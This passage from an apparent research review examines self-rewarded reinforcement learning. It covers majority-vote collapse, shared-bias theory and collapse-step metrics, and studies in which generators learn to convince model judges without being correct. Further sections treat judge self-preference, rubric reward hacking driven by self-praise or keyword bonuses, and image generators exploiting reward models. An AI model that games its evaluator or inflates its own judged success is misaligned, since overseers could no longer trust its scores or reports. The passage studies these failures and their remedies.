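He et al. then trained the same model on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. Repetition doesn't cause the collapse, because the model trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

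Training on the small sets was safe even when the majority votes were wrong. In one run, He and colleagues used 32 problems for which the initial majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on every problem, yet accuracy on separate competition problems had improved. They suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the divergence with 512 problems. The smaller divergence fits their suggestion, but it doesn't explain why a larger set should push every problem towards the same answer.

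Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism. Take $N$ problems with two possible answers each, and write the model's preference on problem $i$ as

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, while $v$ shifts all the answers in the same direction, as a general preference for one number would. Each training step uses one random problem, so it changes $v$ every time but changes a given $u_i$ only once in $N$ steps on average. With more problems, each individual preference takes longer to settle, which gives the shared bias longer to grow.

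The bias grows only while the model is undecided. With three votes per problem, the average push on a preference is

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first answer. When $p$ is between about 0.21 and 0.79, a small shared shift produces a further push in the same direction. Outside that range, the shift dies away. Collapse therefore depends on a race between the shared bias and the individual preferences, and the critical number of problems is about

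$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln(F^*/F_0)}$$

where $F_0$ is the push at the start, $F^*\approx0.096$ is its largest value, and Ding estimated the 2.6 from simulations. With $\lambda=0.1$ and an initial confidence of 62%, the formula gives about 500 problems, close to the 536 in the simulations. Raising the confidence to 70% increases the limit to about 1,900, and above 79% there is no limit.

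Ding tested the idea on a small transformer that compares the sums of two sets of three digits. Changing the network so that it could not shift all its answers together prevented collapse in every run. Adding an adjustable shared bias brought the collapse back, and it happened more often when the bias was stronger. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause the collapse.

The theory is much less reliable at predicting collapse. Forecasts based on the untrained network were right in 71% of cases, counting a probability above one half as a prediction of collapse. That is no better than always predicting collapse. Ding also tried rewarding variety in the answers across a batch. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance, because it settled on another pattern unrelated to the task. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ in a large language model,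 so we can't yet use the formula to calculate how many problems are safe there.

Test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled test questions before answering them, should be fairly safe because it uses small sets of questions. He and colleagues found it stable on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, and Shafayat and colleagues found the same on 30 AIME problems. Shafayat and colleagues' model eventually settled on a separate answer for nearly every question and gave it in every sample, so the reward no longer provided a training signal.

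Even stable training can make a model worse in some ways. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong consensus can eliminate correct answers during such training. A possible example appears in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, in which Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B at test time on majority votes for five maths benchmarks. Its average accuracy per attempt rose from 27.6% to 33.2%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts fell from 46.3% to 37.0%.

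### The collapse step

He et al. propose using how long a model takes to collapse to choose which models are worth training. They define the "model collapse step" as the training step at which reward accuracy, the agreement between majority-vote rewards and true rewards, falls below 1%. By then the model answers nearly every problem consistently, and its answers are nearly always wrong. A model whose favoured answers are more often right should take longer to collapse.

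Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, the models that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning on true answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted this gain better than pass@k did. Finding these steps took an estimated 1.19 billion tokens with settings that make models collapse quickly, compared with 6.66 billion for full training on true answers.

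The correlation is based on only seven models, which form two clusters. Three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and four between steps 112 and 195, so much of the correlation could come from whatever separates the two groups. The measure as defined also requires true answers, because reward accuracy can't be calculated without them, although He et al. say the method doesn't need them. A sudden rise in how often the model gives the same answer to different problems might serve as a substitute that needs no labels.

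### Can training avoid the collapse?

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy on different tests peaked at about the same step, so they needed true answers for only 1% of the DAPO problems to choose a good stopping point. Training was also much more stable when they computed the majority answers once, with the original model, and kept them fixed. Finally, the model kept improving for three epochs when they trained it only on the easiest third of the problems, which they chose without labels by how strongly the model's answers agreed.

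All three remedies fit Ding's account. Fixed labels differ between problems, so the model can't match them all by giving the same answer every time, and easy problems are those on which the model is already confident. But fixed labels also preserve the original model's mistakes. Adding some true labels addresses those mistakes directly, and *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that obtaining them for selected problems substantially reduced collapse.

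Ye and colleagues instead use the vote to train only part of each output. Their method, OM-GRPO, rewards each solution according to how common its final answer is, but leaves that answer's tokens out of the update. Training can still make the reasoning before the answer more likely, but the model can't raise its reward by directly learning to write a particular number.

They trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks:

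| Model | Before | Majority vote, best version | OM-GRPO | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

OM-GRPO came within 0.7 points of training on true answers and stayed stable for ten epochs. Training collapsed again without the mask. When the mask was only weakened, training stayed stable if the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, declined gradually at a half, and collapsed quickly at three quarters. In ordinary majority-vote training, the answer tokens moved away from the original model much faster than the reasoning tokens did.

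These results are the best counterexample to He and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable with rewards of this kind. They suggest that the collapse to one answer comes mainly from a shortcut through the answer tokens, which would be a natural place for Ding's shared bias. But training lasted only ten epochs, which is too short to establish that the method is stable indefinitely, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. The mask also doesn't correct a wrong majority answer, so training still rewards the reasoning that leads to it. A stronger starting model doesn't prevent collapse by itself, since Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed later under ordinary majority voting but still got worse.

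### Checking an answer instead of counting votes

*JURY-RL* (2026) points out that a wrong majority is especially harmful under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If 31 of 32 answers agree, each of them gets an advantage of only about 0.18, while the one that differs gets about −5.6. If the differing answer is the only correct one, training strongly discourages it. *JURY-RL* therefore uses the majority vote only to propose an answer, and uses a formal proof to decide whether that answer earns the reward.

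He et al. tested whether a model could check its own answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Each model wrote an expression, then followed a separate instruction to judge whether the expression was correct, and that judgment became the reward.

Validation accuracy kept improving and ended well above that of models trained on trajectory-level entropy. Agreement between the model's verdicts and the truth fell around step 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the model starting to exploit its own judge. Agreement then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true reward continued to rise. A version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. This version worked with both judging instructions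 the researchers tried, while the base model worked with only one.

The important difference is whether the reward depends on the question. A majority vote rewards an answer for matching the model's other answers, so a model that gives the same answer to every question gets full marks. A Countdown expression has to use the numbers in its own puzzle and reach that puzzle's target, so a fixed expression fails as long as the model checks the arithmetic correctly. Checking an expression is also much easier than finding one, and a small model can do it. In terms of the odds rule, the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, however common either is. Pan and colleagues' image reward has some of the same protection, because one picture can't make every prompt likely.

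The experiment leaves some doubt about how well self-verification works. In describing the reward, He and colleagues mention a program that computes the true score. But they plot the model's own verdicts as a separate training reward, so the program probably served only for measurement and for the comparison run with true rewards. Agreement above 50% is weak evidence, because even a very lenient judge could reach it once most of the expressions were correct. The experiment also compared self-verification with an entropy reward, one of the less stable of the five, so a comparison with majority voting on the same puzzles would be a harder test.

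## When does the generator learn to convince the judge without being right?

A generator can learn to convince the judge without being right when it still makes many mistakes and the judge relies on how plausible an answer looks instead of working out the right one. Training can then make wrong answers more acceptable to the judge without producing more right ones. Researchers have measured this directly in language models, but the evidence for image models is less direct and comes mostly from generators trained on another model's scores.

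### A hidden check on school maths

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about their answers to GSM8K problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged every answer without seeing the solution. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou checked the answers against the correct number for each problem, which neither the judge nor the training used.

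On the 1,319 test problems, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 72% of its own answers before training and 94% afterwards, averaged over three runs. Its accuracy stayed near 20%.

Zhou deliberately kept the generator's accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. This produced many wrong answers to problems the judge could solve, since the same model, acting as judge, solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out itself.

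In one run, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards, while it accepted about 96% of right answers both times. By the odds rule, keeping only the accepted answers would have raised accuracy from 21% to 28% before training, but only from 20% to 21% afterwards. On a smaller set of problems, a frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, 89% instead of 65%. Since the frozen copy could not have become more lenient, the wrong answers themselves must have become more convincing. They had not become longer, and their errors were mostly in the arithmetic.

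As a control, Zhou chose the preferred examples using the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts. The gap between acceptance and accuracy then hardly changed, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only about three points in the control, even with perfect labels. Two short rounds of DPO couldn't teach the model much in this format, so the flat accuracy under self-reward isn't evidence that the judge prevented a large improvement.

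The effect appeared in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, acceptance rose clearly in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

### How large can the gap become?

Let $a$ be the generator's accuracy, and TPR and FPR the judge's true- and false-positive rates. Subtracting accuracy from total acceptance gives

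$$\text{acceptance}-a=(1-a)\,\text{FPR}-a\,(1-\text{TPR})\;\le\;1-a$$

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the generator's accuracy is largest when the judge accepts everything. At an accuracy of 0.20, the gap cannot exceed 0.80. Zhou measured a gap of about 0.74, and the useful result is that training came this close to the limit. If accuracy and acceptance are measured on the same answers, the limit follows from arithmetic and can't be falsified, although Zhou calls it falsifiable.

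| Setting | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct. When the model could reason about maths problems, the gap between the number of accepted and correct answers was small mainly because few answers were wrong. The judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so a small gap doesn't show that the judge is good.

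Even a model that reaches high accuracy may learn to convince the judge without being right if training continues for longer. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) also used GSM8K, but let Qwen3-4B-Base write out its reasoning. The reward was the current model's log-probability of answering "yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained on the true answers. Part of this fast rise probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form.

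When training continued well past this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with repeated assertions that they were correct. The gap between reward and accuracy can grow larger as accuracy falls, so a limit on it calculated from the starting or peak accuracy would have been wrong here.

The two experiments started from similar accuracy, so low accuracy alone doesn't predict how training will turn out. A more likely explanation is that one generator could raise its reward by learning to solve the problems, at least at first, while Zhou's generator, without its reasoning, couldn't improve much that way.

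### Panels of judges

A different judge might catch errors that the model's own judge misses. Zhou had several models rescore the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, without retraining it:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

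These figures come from the run where the panel did best. Its average over three runs was 65% after training. Even in the best run, the panel was hardly stricter than Llama alone, and after training it accepted only about 64% of the right answers. If the three judges' errors had been independent, they would have jointly accepted 47% of the wrong answers.

Zhou explains this with a plausibility signal $s$ that all the judges respond to. Suppose the judges have nothing else in common, and each accepts a wrong answer with a probability ($q_1$, $q_2$ or $q_3$) that rises with $s$. With a bar for the average over all wrong answers,

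$$\overline{q_1q_2q_3}\;\ge\;\overline{q_1}\cdot\overline{q_2}\cdot\overline{q_3}$$

The left side is how often the whole panel accepts a wrong answer, and the right side is how often it would do so if the judges were independent. Training that raises $s$ fools all the judges at once. A single shared signal is a simplification, and the smaller rise for Llama suggests that judges still differ in useful ways.

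Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Rentschler and Roberts also tried averaging the scores of a panel of four models. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Showing the judge the correct answer for just 1% of the training prompts largely prevented this, though it isn't obvious why so few were enough.

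Judges from the same family are probably even less independent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models favour outputs from their own family, including when they grade against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer before scoring. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though it could still see the generator's answer. This test used only 128 problems, so 1.2% probably means one wrong answer got through. On the full test set, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the generator's answer rejected wrong answers equally well and accepted 97% of right ones.

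Suppose the right answer is 42 and the generator says 48. A judge that starts from the 48 may find the steps leading to it reasonable. A judge that has already written 42 sees that the numbers differ. If the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match, a wrong answer passes only when the judge makes the same mistake:

$$\text{FPR}\le 1-\text{judge's own accuracy}$$

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. The rate was 71.9% when the judge was told to recompute the answer, which shows that its work wasn't independent of the answer it was checking.

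Some of the advantage of the judge that solved the problems may come from extra computation rather than from the order of the steps. In the Gemma runs, that judge could write up to 2,048 tokens and use its reasoning mode, while the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens.

When Zhou used the judge's own solutions as the training reward, that reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This stopped the inflation, but the generator's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

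Having the judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can do the task. Zhou tested this without training, by having models pick the best of 16 computer programs. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 0.59, and writing a solution first widened the gap to 0.64. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, it narrowed the gap from 0.38 to 0.23. If the judge and the generator are the same model working in the same way, comparing their answers also won't catch mistakes the model makes consistently. In the main experiment, the judge could reason and the generator could not, which made their errors unusually different.

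The remedy doesn't carry over directly to images or essays because they have no single answer to match. If the judge drew its own three carrots, its picture would differ from the generator's almost everywhere, and deciding which differences matter would require another judgement of plausibility.

Part of the idea may still work for pictures. The judge could count the carrots without knowing how many the prompt asked for, and a program could compare the two numbers. This would keep the prompt from biasing the count, but the judge could still miscount. For an essay, a judge could write its criteria before reading it, though it would still have to decide whether the essay meets them. Zhou leaves these extensions to future work.

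### Does a model favour its own work?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models'. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found it in models judging news summaries, and linked it to how well a model recognised its own writing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced this experiment and three later ones.

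A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. To allow for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three outside models as a reference for quality. If a judge prefers its own answers 70% of the time and the outside models prefer them 60% of the time, only the extra 10 points suggest bias. Some models also underrate their own work. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark.

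Even undeserved preference may have nothing to do with authorship. A model that got a question wrong may be easy to fool with any wrong answer to it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's own losing answer $o_J$ with another model's losing answer $o_K$, and kept the better answer $o_R$ the same:

$$\Delta=P(\text{judge picks }o_J\text{ over }o_R)-P(\text{judge picks }o_K\text{ over }o_R)$$

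Only a positive $\Delta$ counts as self-preference. On MMLU questions, Llama-3.3-70B picked its own worse answer 65% of the time, but $\Delta$ was only 23 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, poor judging accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

On the two sets of news summaries from the 2024 experiment, GPT-4's $\Delta$ was −18 and −23 points, so it was more likely to pick another model's weak summary than a weak one of its own. Some bias remains elsewhere, and it tends to be larger in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 series on MMLU, $\Delta$ rose from 3 points at 3 billion parameters to 19 at 72 billion.

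The 89.6% is the more serious problem for self-reward, because a judge that mistakes wrong answers to hard questions for right ones does harm whatever the training method. Self-preference matters less if it gives every candidate an equal bonus. The candidates all come from the same model, so an equal bonus does harm only if the method accepts everything above a fixed score. Self-preference could still distort the ranking if it is stronger for some outputs than for others. *Who Judges Matters* mentions research linking it to how probable the judge finds a text. If that link holds, the judge would favour the model's most typical outputs, much as rewards based on confidence do.

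### Experiments with known weaknesses

Reward hacking is hard to study on open-ended tasks because nobody has the true score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a compressed version of what people want. Very different outputs can get the same score, and training may find the ones easiest to produce.

One way to observe this is to give the judge a known weakness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. It tested each feature on instruction-following and medical questions and tracked the rubric score separately.

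Reward hacking occurred in six of the eight settings. It began between steps 68 and 478, usually earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. It did not occur in the other two settings, where the researchers suspect the feature was too rare for the model to discover.

Ordinary rubric training raised the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. After training on instruction-following tasks, the model trained with the bonus scored higher than the model trained without it on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers (10.5 versus 8.5), but almost 10 points lower on a separate test of instruction following. Rising win rates with a model grader, such as those in the self-rewarding experiments on AlpacaEval, could hide a similar loss.

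These experiments show how quickly a generator can find a weakness worth 0.5 points, but not how common such weaknesses are in real judges.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-VL models trained to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model from the same series graded their outputs but took no part in this training. When the reward depended only on the form of the output and favoured refusals, the grader classified 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's outputs as reward hacking, and 18.3% of the 32-billion-parameter model's. When the reward also depended on keywords from a reference answer, these figures fell to 25.5% and 11.9%.

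More checking didn't always help. Adding a keyword test for visual evidence raised the smaller model's rate slightly, to 27.7%. On chart questions, having a vision-language model check the evidence worked better than the keyword test, but the same model also graded the results, so it was no longer a hidden check.

A vision-language judge can also fail completely as a reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used one to reward a robot-control policy. The judge often reported success too early, and the policy collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

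### Do image generators show the same failure?

Image generators trained on other models' scores do learn to convince the judge without being right. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro-1B for about 3,000 steps with several outside rewards. These included a model of human preferences, an object detector, and, closest to a self-reward, a vision-language model that checks whether a picture matches its prompt.

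Training on each reward raised that reward's own score, but training on the detector or the matching model lowered scores for appearance. Distorted objects and duplicated limbs appeared under every reward, including a combination of the preference model and the detector. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had such a flaw. The matching model scored both pictures the same in 149 pairs and preferred the flawed one in 14, so it had almost no way to discourage these flaws. A vision-language model instructed specifically to detect such flaws preferred the better picture about 80% of the time, and adding it to the reward made the pictures more realistic.

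A generator can exploit a reward and improve in other respects during the same run. Every trained model scored higher than the original on WISE. With the matching model as the reward, the WISE score for consistency with the prompt rose from 0.24 to 0.32, and the score for realism from 0.36 to 0.48.

Other experiments found similar failures. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the score from a preference model kept rising while image quality collapsed around step 160, with severely oversaturated colours. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a picture that was optimised for a newer preference model and scores highly but gets details of the prompt wrong. This can also happen without training. In *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025), a search for a picture of an analogue clock at 4:45 found one with "4:45" written on the face instead, and the vision-language judge accepted it.

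*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) provides the best human check. It compares two ways of improving Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 prompts. In one, a vision-language model picks the best of 16 pictures. In the other, reinforcement learning trains the generator with GenEval's object detector as the reward. People then labelled one picture from each method for every prompt.

| Who judged the pictures | Best of 16: correct | Reinforcement learning: correct |
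|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Another vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| A detector similar to the reward | 59.5% | 70.4% |

Each automatic judge favoured the method that used a model like itself. The second vision-language model accepted 34.7% of the wrong pictures that the first had picked (about 41 of 118), but only 18.8% of the wrong pictures from reinforcement learning (about 18 of 96). The two vision-language models come from different families, so this resembles the shared errors in Zhou's panel. But some of the difference may arise because the generators make different kinds of mistakes. The detector instead missed more of the correct pictures in the best-of-16 set, which exaggerated a real advantage of reinforcement learning.

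No published study of image self-reward appears to include a hidden check as strong as Zhou's. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, scores on three outside benchmarks rose along with the self-reward, which is a better result than Zhou's, where accuracy didn't rise. But an average score can improve while the remaining wrong pictures become harder for the judge to reject. Han and colleagues checked individual verdicts, but they compared the judge before and after training only on pictures from the untrained model.

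Image models could easily fail this way. On GenEval's position prompts, untrained Show-o already had a gap of 0.70 out of a possible 0.72, so training could hardly make its verdicts less informative. Janus-Pro would be a better test on prompts that match colours to objects, since its gap there was only 0.09 out of a possible 0.29.

A comparable check would need people to label pictures from before and after training as right or wrong, without knowing which set each came from. The original judge could then score both sets, and researchers could compare the share of wrong pictures it accepts in each. With about 100 wrong pictures per set, they would usually detect a rise in that share from 30% to 50%.
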